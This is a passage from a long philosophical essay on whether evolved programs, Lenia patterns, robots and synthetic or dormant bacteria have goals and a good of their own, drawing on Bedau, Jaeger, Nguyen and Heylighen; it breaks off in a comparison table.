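To test whether this pattern needed both components, Froese and Di Paolo recorded one of them during a successful trial. They then restarted the trial from the same position and let the other component interact with the recording. After some initial contact, the two moved past each other and went in opposite directions. The recording could not respond to its partner, so small differences caused by noise in the simulation presumably added up.

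The components' oscillations therefore sustain the interaction, and the interaction sustains the oscillations. This is circular in the same way as a membrane and enzymes that maintain each other, but it maintains much less, because both components and their controllers remain intact when the pattern breaks down. Froese and Di Paolo point out that nothing in the model creates these controllers. They also deny that the pair is autonomous, because it has nothing else to interact with and moving along the line makes no clear difference to whether the pattern continues. The result shows that selection can produce mutual dependence, but between two movements rather than between things that would otherwise fall apart.

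### Patterns that rebuild themselves

In a cellular automaton, a pattern can exist without any permanent components. The best-known example is the glider in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A glider consists of five "on" cells, and every four steps the rules recreate the same shape one cell further along a diagonal. No cell moves, and no file stores the glider's shape. The glider continues only because each arrangement of cells leads to the next.

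Lenia, invented by Bert Chan, is a continuous version of the Game of Life in which each cell has a value between 0 and 1. Its basic rule is

$A^{t+\Delta t}(x) = \left[A^t(x) + \Delta t\;G\big((K * A^t)(x)\big)\right]_0^1$

Here $A^t(x)$ is the value of the cell at position $x$ and time $t$, and $K * A^t$ is a weighted average of the values around it. The growth function $G$ turns this average into an increase or a decrease, and the brackets mean that the result is clipped to between 0 and 1. If a cell has a value of 0.5 and its surroundings give a growth of −0.4, a time step of 0.1 lowers it to 0.46. A pattern lasts only if its regions keep one another's values from fading or spreading across the grid.

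Few rules produce patterns that last, and fewer produce ones that move. People had found some moving patterns by hand, but many dissolved when they ran into something. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, automated the search. They added obstacles to the grid, areas that patterns could not enter. The search program repeatedly picked a target position and adjusted both Lenia's rule and the starting pattern so that the pattern would end up there despite the obstacles. The targets got harder as the search went on.

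The program calculated which small adjustments would bring a pattern closer to its target, so it was not a genetic algorithm. It found patterns that changed shape when they hit an obstacle, then recovered and moved on. They had no separate sensors, and an obstacle could affect them only by disturbing their structure. They also coped with conditions that the search had not included, such as collisions with one another, changes of scale and random updating of cells. When several shared a grid, they sometimes attracted one another or reproduced. Hamon and colleagues describe them as autopoietic entities with a primitive form of agency.

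Lenia patterns come much closer to maintaining themselves than the vehicle does. A vehicle's control table stays in memory whatever the vehicle does, but a Lenia pattern lasts only as long as its regions keep recreating one another. The same process moves the pattern round an obstacle and keeps it intact. The patterns do not produce the rule that governs them, but bacteria don't produce the laws of chemistry either. A more serious objection is that a pattern may not contain distinct structures with different roles. If it doesn't, it is more like a candle flame or a hurricane than a cell, and Mossio and colleagues would not attribute functions to its parts.

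Lenia also has nothing like food, because values can rise without anything being used up elsewhere. Its successor, Flow-Lenia, conserves the total amount of matter on the grid, so a pattern can grow only by taking matter from its surroundings. The paper *Flow-Lenia* (2025) uses this world to study how evolution might arise inside it. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) uses automated search to look for varied ecosystems in it.

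Some of these patterns are also less robust than they look. According to *Continuous Game of Life* (2026), Lenia's gliders tend to become unstable and vanish as the time steps get shorter, so their survival depends partly on the step length the programmer chose. Versions of Lenia that don't force values to stay between 0 and 1 still have gliders when time is continuous, though with different shapes. *Continuous Game of Life* combines several of these approaches in a simpler continuous model, whose patterns move and copy themselves.

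### Does a simulated metabolism maintain anything?

The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee would say that none of these patterns maintains itself, however well it copes with obstacles. In *Simulations, Realizations, and Theories of Life* (1989), he distinguished a simulation, which represents something in symbols, from a realization, a material system that has the relevant properties itself. On this view, adding detail to a simulation of a cell never turns it into a cell, and a simulated metabolism maintains nothing. The computer does physical work to calculate a Lenia pattern, but it would do almost exactly the same work on an empty grid.

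The objection is strong against simulated food and bodies, but it less clearly applies to self-copying programs. Thomas Ray treated memory as the material his Tierra programs lived on and processor time as their energy. Such a program writes a second copy of its code into the computer's memory, whether or not anyone interprets this as copying itself. The programs compete for a real and limited resource, and if one overwrites its neighbour, electrical charges change in a memory chip and the neighbour is gone.

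The philosopher Margaret Boden considered this reply in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999), where she distinguished three senses of metabolism. In the weakest sense, a system only has to depend on energy, and the programs qualify because they stop when someone turns off the computer. In the second sense, a system has to collect, store and use its own supply of energy, which some robots could do but programs could not. In the strongest sense, which is the one that fits living things, it has to use that energy to build and maintain its own body through many interlocking chemical exchanges. This excludes both programs and ordinary robots, so Boden concluded that virtual creatures are not alive.

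Ordinary computer memory shows why she is right about individual programs. Most computers store each bit in main memory as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge would leak away in a fraction of a second, so the memory's circuits rewrite it many times a second. They do this for a self-copying program, a vehicle's control table and random bytes alike, so the program does nothing to preserve its own bits.

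A line of self-copying programs is a harder case. In the soup of random code, programs constantly overwrite one another, so a type of program that stopped copying itself would soon disappear. Such a line persists through what its members do, unlike a line of vehicles. If a line of descent can maintain itself, as Saborido and colleagues argue, a line of self-copying programs is the best candidate among the evolved programs.

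However, the programs rely on a processor that neither they nor their ancestors made. Similarly, a virus carries the genes for its own proteins but depends on an infected cell's machinery to make them. The virus at least contributes to its own construction, since some of its genes lead the cell to build the virus's coat. A self-copying program doesn't produce or repair any part of the computer, so its line can persist by copying only as long as something else maintains the computer.

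### Jaeger's argument against artificial agents

Most people who accept Boden's conclusion could still allow that a program has goals without being alive. The philosopher and biologist Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, denies this. He means "agency" in a minimal sense that applies to bacteria and requires no thought or intention. His argument runs roughly as follows:

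1. An agent is a system that sets and pursues goals of its own.
2. Organisms can do this because they manufacture themselves. Their most basic goal is to go on doing so.
3. Algorithms do not manufacture themselves. They work towards targets, and in a computational environment, that people have provided.
4. Therefore an algorithm's goals always come from outside, and it is not an agent.

Jaeger accepts that a computer can imitate self-production. People have known for decades how to make self-producing patterns in cellular automata, and some programs rewrite their own rules. But he thinks such a simulation would be incomplete and cut off from the physical world. In a cell, the genes specify enzymes that read and copy the genes, so what one might call the software helps make the hardware. Computer engineers keep software and hardware as separate as possible, which lets the same program run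 on many machines.

The claim about targets does not hold for implicit selection. Nobody gave the self-copying programs in the random soup a target, and Bredeche and Montanier's robots had no score. Jaeger says that an algorithm always acts on behalf of some agent, but it is hard to say on whose behalf a program copied itself in Ofria's experiment when Ofria was trying to stop it. Jaeger could reply that people still provided the computational environment. They did, but organisms don't provide their own physical laws or sunlight either. His remaining claim is that these programs do not manufacture themselves. If he is right about that, he would say that they have no goals at all, rather than goals imposed from outside.

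Jaeger also argues that an algorithm cannot use energy to persist, because people can store it, delete it and load it again without affecting how well it works. But storage is not a good test. Microbiologists keep *E. coli* frozen for years and then revive it, and a frozen cell does no work to keep itself going. The two differ only when they are active, because the thawed cell has to rebuild itself constantly, while the program can run for as long as the computer does without renewing anything.

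Putting a program in a robot does not solve the problem, in his view, because people also have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program. This is true of the robots described so far. But artificial evolution does not always keep software and hardware separate. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to configure a real chip to tell a low tone from a high one. The resulting circuit used physical properties of the chip that an engineer would normally ignore. Some of its components had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them. It also performed worse on a different part of the chip.

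Thompson's circuit was therefore not "physics-free", Jaeger's description of simulations on digital computers. But the circuit did not make or repair the chip, and Thompson chose its task. The example weakens Jaeger's claim that evolved code must be isolated from its physical medium, and does not affect his claim about self-manufacture.

Chemical systems are different because they can produce their own materials. In the early 1990s Pier Luigi Luisi and his colleagues made micelles, tiny clusters of soap-like molecules, that speed up a reaction which produces more of the same molecules. No programmer gave these micelles a target, but each has far fewer distinct parts than a cell and does not search for anything.

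In 2014 Lee Cronin's group in Glasgow described a machine that applied artificial evolution to oil droplets. It mixed oils in different proportions, placed droplets of each mixture in a dish and filmed them. A genetic algorithm selected recipes by how the droplets behaved, for example by how much they moved. The droplets were physical and used chemical energy to move, but they did not make their own oil, and the researchers had chosen what to reward. They come closer to self-maintenance than a simulated vehicle does, but not as close as Luisi's micelles, which were not produced by artificial evolution.

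Jaeger does not rule out that people could create an agent, but he thinks a biological laboratory is more likely to do it than a computer scientist. His argument is more convincing about where self-manufacture can take place than about whose goals a system has, because somebody can impose a target on a droplet made of real chemicals, and a program on an ordinary computer can run without an imposed target.

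### Robots with something to lose

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio have proposed making robots physically vulnerable on purpose, whereas engineers usually try to make them tough. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they point out that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals these are. They suggest that a machine should have an overriding goal of preserving itself, as organisms do. Its soft body would have sensors throughout to register pressure, strain and damage. The robot would learn to connect what it sees and hears with the condition of its body, and they think it might then have something equivalent to feelings, which it could use to evaluate its own behaviour.

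This is only a proposal, but it would be an important improvement on Di Paolo's robots. Di Paolo could have set the bounds on a neuron's activity anywhere, whereas the strain at which a soft skin tears depends on the material, not on the program. Pattee's objection would not apply either, because the damage to a torn skin is real. Some soft materials can even close a cut by themselves.

Closing a cut is still repair rather than production, since the robot would not make new skin. Man and Damasio could program the robot to preserve itself, but they could equally program it to seek out sharp objects until it fell apart. Evolution could supply the goal of self-preservation without a programmer. If soft robots passed on their controllers by contact, as Bredeche and Montanier's simulated robots did, controllers that led them onto sharp objects would soon vanish. The robots would still need people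 to make them a new skin when the old one wore out.

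## What could make success good for the system itself?

A tear in a soft robot's skin is real damage, but that doesn't settle whether it is bad for the robot. A stone loses material when it cracks, and nobody thinks the stone is worse off. Likewise, one vehicle finds 8 units of food in the simulation and another finds 2, but this doesn't show that the first has done well by any standard of its own. Lasting longer doesn't show this either, since a plastic bag may outlast a butterfly by centuries without being better off.

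Some philosophers argue that genuine teleology requires intrinsic normativity, a standard of success or failure that arises from the system itself. Mark Bedau, who built the simulated bugs with Packard, argues that it requires value, so something happens for the sake of an end only if reaching that end is good for someone or something.

### Clay crystals

In a 1991 paper, Bedau imagined a lifeless planet on which crystals evolve. Futility Closet's *Evolution Without Life* (2022) summarises how this could happen in ordinary clay and mud. A crystal grows in layers, and each layer copies the arrangement of atoms in the layer below, including its defects. When the crystal is large enough, it breaks, and the pieces become seeds for new crystals. New defects arise at random and can affect a crystal's shape, how fast it grows and when it breaks.

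The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that life began with evolving clays. Richard Dawkins illustrated the idea with a sticky clay that happens to dam streams. A shallow pool forms behind the clay and dries out, and the wind carries its dust to other streams, where it seeds more of the same clay.

This clay meets all four conditions of the selected-effect account. Some clays are stickier than others, the sticky ones dam more streams, damming gives them more offspring, and that is why sticky clay is now common. On this account, the function of its stickiness would be to dam streams. Yet it seems absurd to say that the clay dams a stream in order to spread. Bedau concluded that natural selection is not enough for teleology.

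Garson's population requirement excludes pebbles on a beach, but it doesn't obviously exclude the crystals, since they may compete for the same dissolved minerals. *Do Clay Crystals and Rocks Have Functions?* reviews several replies to such cases, including accepting that the crystals have functions. That reply is consistent, and accepting it concedes little if "function" means only an effect that selection favoured. But in that sense, an evolved program could have functions without anything happening for the program's sake.

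The self-copying programs that arose from random code are much like the crystals. They sometimes make errors when they copy themselves, and the better copiers become common. If the crystals have no purposes, these programs need something besides selection to have purposes.

Restricting functions to the parts of living things would exclude the crystals, as Nguyen agrees in *A Functional Naturalism*. But the restriction doesn't explain why being alive should matter, and it depends on a disputed boundary between living and nonliving things. Nguyen notes that Bedau himself later defended a view of life on which crystals count as alive.

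### A marble with a purpose

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau uses pendulums to test whether complicated behaviour is enough to give a system a goal, if selection isn't. A pendulum returns to rest after a push, but nobody thinks it has a goal. Bedau hangs the weight from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature, adds a magnet to help pull the weight back, and makes the temperature depend on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The resulting system no more has a goal than the original pendulum.

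Bedau also disputes Nagel's reason for excluding the marble in a bowl, which was that the laws of nature alone bring it back to the middle. He replies that the structure of the system matters too, because the marble stops returning if someone shatters the bowl.

Bedau then changes the example in two ways, each of which seems to give the marble a purpose. In one, an animal keeps its balance using an organ like a marble in a bowl. In the other, people put the bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. The marble rolls as before, but its rolling now benefits the animal or the people. He concludes that the original marble lacked a purpose at least partly because its rolling benefited no one.

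An animal's organ benefits the animal itself, while a bowl benefits its user. An evolved vehicle that gives a researcher useful results is like the bowl. Finding food would be the vehicle's own goal only if it were good for the vehicle.

According to Bedau, X is good for Y only if Y has interests that don't depend on how much anyone else values Y, and X promotes those interests or is part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even if no one cares about the plant. A vortex in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but Bedau denies that the water is good for it, because a vortex can't be better or worse off.

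### Must the benefit explain the behaviour?

A good result can also be a coincidence. If a stone rolls across the entrance of an ants' nest and keeps out the rain, the ants benefit, but the stone is not there to keep them dry. In *Where's the Good in Teleology?* (1992), Bedau distinguished grades of teleology according to the part that value plays. In the fullest grade, the benefit itself helps to explain the behaviour. One can write this as

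$A \text{ does } B \text{ because } (B \text{ leads to } C \text{, and } C \text{ is good})$

The position of the brackets matters. Suppose ants move onto the planet and nest in the dried-out pools. Damming streams is now good for the ants, and it also explains why the sticky clay spreads. But the clay would have spread just as well without the ants, so "$C$ is good" belongs outside the brackets.

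Value can help explain what a person does because people act on what they think is good. Someone who takes an umbrella, for example, does so partly because they think it would be good to stay dry. It is harder to see how value could help explain what a plant does. Its roots grow towards water because this kept its ancestors alive and they left more offspring. Adding that the water was good for those ancestors doesn't seem to explain anything more.

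A defender can answer that a plant's good consists in staying alive and flourishing, so the explanation already mentions the good. Bedau and Packard treated their bugs in much the same way. But the clay's spreading explains why there is so much sticky clay, just as the bugs' survival explains why their genes are common. Excluding the clay requires an independent reason to deny that spreading is good for it. Bedau says that plants can be better or worse off and stones can't, but he acknowledges that explaining why would require a theory of value, which he doesn't offer there.

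### Nguyen's defence of value in biology

Nguyen thinks a theory of what makes things good for an organism can wait, because we can know that functions involve a good without having one. The central principle is that a part of a living system has the function of doing something only if doing it is, in itself, good for that system. Pumping blood is good for a person, but the heart's noise is not, since the person would be just as well off if the heart pumped silently.

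Biologists routinely state facts about functions, so if functions involve value, some scientific facts do too. Nguyen therefore rejects value-free naturalism's claim that scientific facts are never evaluative, but keeps its claim that science can in principle cover everything real.

One objection concerns a man whose torturers will never release him and who would be better off dead. His heart still has the function of pumping blood, although this prolongs his suffering. Nguyen answers that the pumping only has to be good for him in some respect, not overall.

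A value-free naturalist can reply that selection already accounts for the ordinary cases. The heart's pumping helped its owners reproduce and the noise it makes did not, so the explanation need not mention anyone's good. Against this reply, Nguyen describes Eve, the first living cell that biologists will build from non-living molecules. Eve has a container, a metabolism, and a store of information that controls its growth and reproduction. The part that runs the metabolism seems to have a function, because Eve would die without it, but Eve has no ancestors, so past selection cannot explain that function.

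To test whether the function comes from the biologists' intentions, Nguyen adds Alice, an expert who bumps her head and starts to confuse the part that runs the metabolism with the part that stores information. She still knows how to put the molecules together, and builds an exact duplicate of Eve, called Steve. Nobody intended the part that runs Steve's metabolism to do that, and selection never favoured it for doing so. Nguyen argues that running the metabolism is still its function, because this keeps Steve alive.

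These cells are less far-fetched than Swampman. By 2016 Steen Rasmussen's team had made chemical systems with most of the necessary abilities, though not yet self-copying DNA. But the argument relies on the same intuition as Swampman. Nguyen assumes that whether an organism's part has a function depends only on what the organism is like now. Millikan denies this, and she could say that Steve's metabolism is useful but has no function yet.

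The naturalist could also adopt the organizational account, on which the part has a function because Steve maintains it and it helps maintain Steve. Nguyen argues against such views with an example that Bedau took from Robert Van Gulick. A stick in a stream gets caught against a rock, and the backwash it creates keeps it there. The stick's position sustains itself, but the stick doesn't create the backwash in order to stay put. This is a good objection to the idea that whatever sustains itself has a function, but it is less effective against Mossio and colleagues' three conditions, because the stick produces no parts.

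A third option is to replace the everyday idea of function with a value-free one. Nguyen objects that many ordinary beliefs about functions would then be false. Biologists might accept that consequence, but a value-free definition would not settle whether finding food is good for the vehicle.

Nguyen's principle also has a counterexample in the *E. coli* cells that burst to release a toxin. Nguyen regards reproduction as good in some respect for an animal that dies after mating. But a cell that bursts neither survives nor reproduces, so if bursting has a function, it serves some good other than the cell's own.

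### Four possible sources of a good

Reproduction may be good for some creatures that already have interests, but it is a poor explanation of how anything comes to have them. If surviving and reproducing were good for whatever does them, finding food would benefit a vehicle by improving its chance of leaving copies. It wouldn't help the vehicle survive, because every trial lasts the same length of time. A self-copying program would benefit whenever it copied itself. But by the same reasoning, it would be good for a clay crystal to reproduce by breaking into pieces. People who decide not to have children also aren't necessarily worse off for it.

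Self-maintenance is a more plausible source, because a system that has to keep rebuilding itself can fail at something even without an observer. The vehicle has no good of this kind, since its food doesn't maintain it. Neither does an individual self-copying program, because the computer's circuits preserve its code. A line of such programs does depend on its members' copying, so the line might have a good even if no single program did. But a line would be an odd beneficiary, and Bedau's vortex illustrates that a system can need something without benefiting from it. Requiring adaptivity would exclude the vortex, which does nothing to counter a threat, but one would still have to explain why a threat is bad for a system just because the system counters it.

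Others think that something is good for you if you want it, or would want it if you knew enough. On this view it doesn't matter who caused you to want it, so a programmer could choose the goal. But the vehicle doesn't seem to want anything. It has four fixed responses, and no state that represents having food as better than not having it. The self-copying programs have even less that resembles a desire. A vehicle that learned to value situations leading to food would be a better candidate. But its programmer could just as easily have rewarded it for hitting walls, and if its learned values amounted to desires, hitting walls would be good for it.

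A desire theory implies that nothing is good for a plant, because plants can't want anything. The philosopher Tom Regan distinguished between having an interest in something and taking an interest in it. Nguyen uses this distinction to argue that water can be in a plant's interests even though the plant has no attitude towards it. Desire theorists can say only that the plant needs water to stay alive.

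Finally, success might be good for a system only if the system can feel. Peter Singer holds that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things, so a schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against its interests. Nothing about the vehicle's table of four responses suggests that missing the food hurts, and nothing about a self-copying program suggests that it enjoys copying. Feeling explains better than the other three why success would matter to the system itself. But if every purpose required feeling, plants would have no purposes, and probably bacteria wouldn't either. It may be more reasonable to say that feeling gives rise to one especially important kind of good.

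### Values from selection and self-production

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) combines the first two sources. Like Weber and Varela, Heylighen holds that whatever supports an organism's self-production is good for it, and whatever threatens this process is bad. In his account, natural selection then gives organisms ways to tell the difference in time to act.

Heylighen calls these "vicarious selectors", a term he takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. When a poisonous berry tastes bitter, an animal can spit it out before being poisoned, so taste does some of the selecting that death would otherwise do. Such selectors make mistakes, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet, but organisms that make the same mistake systematically tend to die out. Even a single cell has a simple selector in its membrane, which lets in nutrients and keeps out many toxins. More complex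 animals add hunger, pain, fear and eventually reasoning. These selectors often conflict, and they don't combine into a single score.

The vehicle, by contrast, has a single score, which is outside it in the program that chooses which genomes to copy. Nothing in the vehicle registers whether it is doing well.

Heylighen applies his theory to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. They don't produce their own components. Data centres supply them with power, which plays no part in their answers. People select them for their usefulness, so he says that they have "acquired preferences rather than inherent values". He concludes that they have no feelings and no drive of their own to dominate anyone, although they could still harm people while pursuing a user's goal. He doubts that a robot body would be enough to change this, because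 its hard materials don't need constant renewal. But he does not restrict feeling to biological organisms in principle.

Only one of the argument's two reasons for denying values to AI applies to self-copying programs. Nobody selects these programs for usefulness, and those that copy themselves persist. But they don't produce the machinery that keeps them going, so on Heylighen's theory they lack the process from which values arise. He does think that simulating self-producing networks could help explain how goals emerge.

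His account is more convincing about how organisms detect what helps them than about why those things are good for them. A selector for bitter tastes protects an animal's life whether or not living is good for the animal.

### Do artefacts have a good of their own?

Purpose, interests and moral status are easy to confuse. A can opener has a purpose, but few people think it has interests. Something has interests if it can be better or worse off for its own sake. It has moral status if people ought to take those interests into account.

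The philosopher Sune Holm argued in 2012 that, on the organizational account, organisms have interests and artefacts don't. A bacterium helps maintain the conditions it needs to exist, and so would a cell built from scratch, whatever its makers intended, but a car doesn't. Some environmental ethicists believe that all living things deserve moral consideration, and Holm's view would let them include synthetic organisms without including cars. On this view, the vehicle and the self-copying program would have no interests, since neither maintains itself.

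John Basl objected that the organizational account would also give purposes to hurricanes and candle flames. In 2013 he and Ronald Sandler defended the selection-based alternative, which leads to a surprising result:

1. A plant has its parts because selection favoured them for their effects.
2. Anything with parts of this kind is organized towards ends.
3. Anything organized towards ends has a good of its own, and whatever helps it to achieve those ends is good for it.
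4. Therefore the plant has a good of its own.

The same argument works for a car, because engineers selected its wheels for what wheels do. Basl and Sandler looked for a difference between organisms and artefacts that would keep the argument from applying to artefacts. Organisms respond to changes and preserve themselves, but a computer also speeds up its fan when it gets hot. People make artefacts for their own use, but growers also breed blueberry bushes for their fruit, and alkaline soil is still bad for the bushes. Even if parents deliberately raise a child to want to be a musician, the ambition is the child's.

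They concluded that if the selection-based account is right, artefacts have a good of their own. Rust would be bad for cars even after people had died out. The vehicle would also have a good, since selection favoured its rule for finding food, and so would the self-copying programs. It is hard to see how they could deny that the clay crystals have one too.

The third step is the weakest. It implies that lighting a bomb's fuse is good for the bomb, because a bomb's purpose is to explode. This is acceptable if it means only that lighting the fuse helps the bomb do what bombs are for, but then "good for" adds nothing to "purpose". If it means that the bomb is better off, it is very hard to believe. The musician example doesn't help, because the child in it wants something and can be disappointed.

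Basl and Sandler say that a plant has a good because it has ends, whereas Bedau says that its ends depend on what is good for it. Bedau acknowledges that combining two such theories might seem circular, but replies that concepts can clarify each other even if neither is more basic. That may be true of plants, since most people already accept that they have both ends and a good. It doesn't help with the vehicle, because someone who doubts that it has ends will also doubt that it has a good, and combining the theories gives no independent way to establish either.

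Basl and Sandler held that having a good of one's own is necessary but not sufficient for moral consideration, so even if cars and frying pans have such a good, we might owe them nothing. The same caution applies to evolved programs. Even if the vehicle's rule is for finding food, it doesn't follow that food makes the vehicle better off. And even if food did, it wouldn't follow that a programmer wrongs the vehicle by ending the simulation.

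## Which difference from a bacterium carries the weight?

The vehicle differs from *E. coli* in so many ways that comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. The bacterium has a metabolism, a body made of living matter and billions of years of ancestors that nobody bred, and the vehicle has none of these. A better test is to change one thing about a bacterium at a time. If it still seems to have ends of its own after losing a feature, then lacking that feature can't be what disqualifies the vehicle.

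### A bacterium without ancestors

Suppose molecules in a warm pond came together by chance to form an exact duplicate of *E. coli*. It swims up sugar gradients, digests the sugar and divides. On the selected-effect account, its flagella are not for anything, just as Swampman's heart is not for pumping blood. Yet anyone who says an ordinary bacterium seeks food would probably say the same of this one.

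Millikan didn't expect to meet such a duplicate. Goldraij (2024), in *La naturaleza de las funciones propias en los productos de la biología*, quotes her 1989 remark that nothing complex enough to survive and reproduce has ever existed without a history that gives its parts functions. This is probably true, but it doesn't help decide whether the history is what matters, because every known bacterium has both the history and the metabolism. The duplicate has the metabolism without the history, so a requirement of past selection would exclude it.

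### Cells with synthetic genomes

The nearest real case is a cell whose genome was made from a DNA sequence stored in a computer file. In *Creation of a bacterial cell controlled by a chemically synthesized genome*, Gibson, Glass and colleagues (2010) used the recorded sequence of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a small parasitic bacterium, to make a genome of 1.08 million base pairs from chemicals. They then transplanted it into a cell of a related species, *M. capricolum*. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn1.0, had no other DNA, and it grew and divided.

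*Rewriting the blueprint of life by synthetic genomics and genome engineering* describes how the researchers joined 1,078 short pieces of DNA into 109 longer ones, then into 11, and finally into a complete genome. This genome differed from the natural one by four "watermark" sequences, one deliberate deletion and a few harmless changes.

The philosopher Sune Holm argued in 2013 that organisms designed by synthetic biologists would have no evolutionary history, and so no functions in Millikan's sense. Goldraij replies that syn1.0's genome is a copy by Millikan's definition, because it shares the original's properties and would have been different if the original sequence had been different. Its genes therefore keep the functions they had in natural cells. They also have functions derived from the researchers' intentions, but these are the same functions, because the researchers intended a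 working copy.

Goldraij's reply is convincing for syn1.0. Holm's view fits better with proteins that researchers design from scratch, with sequences unlike any in nature. But if such a protein digested a cell's food, it would help keep the cell alive whatever its origin.

Syn1.0 also shows that a bacterium still has goals after its genome has been stored in a file and copied by a machine, so neither the storage nor the copying can disqualify the vehicle.

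The same institute then removed as many genes as it could. Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, first chose the genes to delete mostly from what biologists already knew. They tested this design in eight segments, and only one of the eight gave a living cell. They then disrupted genes at random and sorted syn1.0's 901 genes by the results:

- 240 were essential.
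- 229 were "quasi-essential", meaning that cells grew more slowly without them.
- 432 seemed unnecessary.

The final cell, syn3.0, had 473 genes. It took about three hours to double, compared with one hour for syn1.0, according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*.

Hutchison and colleagues could not say what 149 of these genes do. They knew the cell needed most of them, because it died or grew poorly without them. This fits the organizational account, since a gene can help maintain the cell even if nobody knows how.

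Syn3.0 does not swim towards sugar or anything else. It lives in a rich broth that contains ready-made building blocks, and it regulates itself much less than *E. coli* does. Anyone who thinks that even this cell has staying alive as an end of its own must base that view on something other than a flexible search for food.

In *Evolution of a minimal cell* (2023), Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues let a close, 493-gene relative of syn3.0 evolve for 2,000 generations over 300 days. They repeatedly moved samples to fresh broth, so cells that grew faster left more descendants. The minimal cell started out 53 per cent less fit than syn1.0 in direct competition and ended with 0.998 of the original syn1.0's fitness, recovering almost everything it had lost with the deleted genes. The population was so large, and mutation so frequent, that every position in the genome mutated more than 250 times.

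Nobody wrote a scoring rule for these cells, but people designed their genome, mixed their food and decided when to transfer them. Even so, the cells hardly seem to have been growing on the researchers' behalf, and the same goes for bacteria that a microbiologist keeps short of sugar.

### Bacteria bred for a purpose

In directed evolution, people choose what to select for, as they do in a genetic algorithm. Researchers mutate a gene, test the variants, keep the best and repeat. Suppose a researcher breeds *E. coli* to glow. Like the OncoMouse's tumours, the glow may have a function, but it does nothing for the cell. Goldraij would say the researcher has added a derived function to a cell that already had many older ones. The glowing strain still looks for food, and nobody would think it now does so on the researcher's behalf.

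A strain of bacteria bred to find food is a closer comparison with the vehicle. Suppose the researcher puts sugar at one end of a tube, waits an hour, and breeds only from the bacteria that have reached it. She uses the same kind of score as the vehicle's programmer and gets the same kind of behaviour. But her bacteria eat the sugar and build membrane and enzymes from it, so seeking sugar seems to be their own end, even though a person selected for it.

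This counts against the idea that a goal belongs to the programmer because the programmer wrote the fitness function. Kingma, who regards human selection as a form of natural selection, would expect this. The two cases differ because sugar keeps the bacterium alive, while the vehicle's food only raises a number.

### Dormant spores

A bacterium that has stopped keeping itself in existence is a problem for the view that self-maintenance is what matters. *E. coli* doesn't form spores, but the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* does when it starves. The core of such a spore is only about 35 per cent water, compared with about 80 per cent after it revives (Youk 2026, *Dry versus wet dormancy*). Molecules inside can hardly move, so almost no chemistry takes place. Dormant *Bacillus* spores also lack ATP and NADH, which active cells use to carry energy (Korza, Abini-Agbomson and colleagues 2017,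 *Levels of L-malate and other low molecular weight metabolites in spores*).

A *B. subtilis* spore comes very close to doing nothing, but some other spores are more active. Yeast spores stay moist and slowly go on making some proteins. *A Waking Review* cites experiments in which spores of *Streptomyces*, another soil bacterium, seemed to get energy for their upkeep by oxidizing hydrogen from the air.

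A dormant spore can still respond to food. Nutrients bind to receptors that the cell made before it became dormant. This releases stored chemicals, lets water in and breaks down the inner wall, all without the spore spending energy on sensing. The response is selective. *Enantiomer sensing enables social avoidance by bacterial spores* describes tests that exposed spores to fluid in which other bacteria had grown. Only 3 of 24 species' fluids made more than 10 per cent of the spores germinate within two hours.

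Spores even have a kind of memory, since a brief pulse of nutrients makes more of them germinate after a second pulse. How they store it is disputed. *Thioflavin-T does not report on electrochemical potential and memory* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) rejects the evidence that spores store it as an electrical potential.

It is debatable whether this counts as flexible behaviour. A spore can't try another route to food, and once it has germinated it can't easily go back. But unlike a falling stone, it waits for suitable conditions before germinating.

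A dormant spore maintains itself only if the capacity to do so is enough. It seems better to say that the spore's ends are suspended, or that it still has them because it can resume making itself, than to deny that it has any until it germinates. Otherwise a bacterium would lose its purpose in a drought and regain it when rain came. Youk describes dormancy as preserving the capacity for sustained activity, which is what the bacterium builds its spore to do.

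A spore and a frozen *E. coli* both differ from a vehicle's stored file because they can resume producing themselves, whereas the vehicle never produced itself.

### Viruses

A virus particle outside a cell is as inert as a bacterial spore, and natural selection has shaped it just as thoroughly. But in a rich broth, the spore will start to grow and the virus won't, because it has no metabolism and can't make its proteins without a host cell. People can also store a virus's genome sequence in a computer file and rebuild the virus from it. According to *Large-Scale de novo Oligonucleotide Synthesis for Whole-Genome Synthesis and Data Storage*, Eckard Wimmer's team made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002.

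Viruses have a little flexibility. Lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, can burst its host straight away or insert its genes into the host's DNA and wait. The host's condition affects which happens, but the host's machinery carries out both.

People disagree about whether a virus is trying to spread or only spreads. Someone who thinks selection is enough for purpose should say it is trying. They will then find it hard to deny the same of an Avida program, which also descends from successful copiers and depends on machinery it doesn't make. Someone who thinks purpose requires self-maintenance can deny that either is trying.

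How much a system has to make for itself is a matter of degree, even among bacteria, so no sharp line separates them from viruses in this respect. *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, while Moger-Reischer and colleagues mention that some bacteria that live only inside other organisms' cells have fewer than 200 genes for proteins. These bacteria get much of what they need from their hosts.

### The artificial cases

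An imagined robot does much more than the vehicle or the Avida program. Its controller evolved without an explicit fitness score, among robots that passed on their programs by contact. The robot models its own body, drives to places where it can recharge, and replaces worn motors before they fail.

| Case | Selected for its effects? | Flexible behaviour? | Self-model? | Makes and maintains its own parts? | What might give it a good of its own |
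|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary *E. coli* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Selection or self-maintenance |
| Chance duplicate | No | Yes | No | Yes, once it is running | Self-maintenance |
| *E. coli* bred to find sugar | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Selection or self-maintenance |
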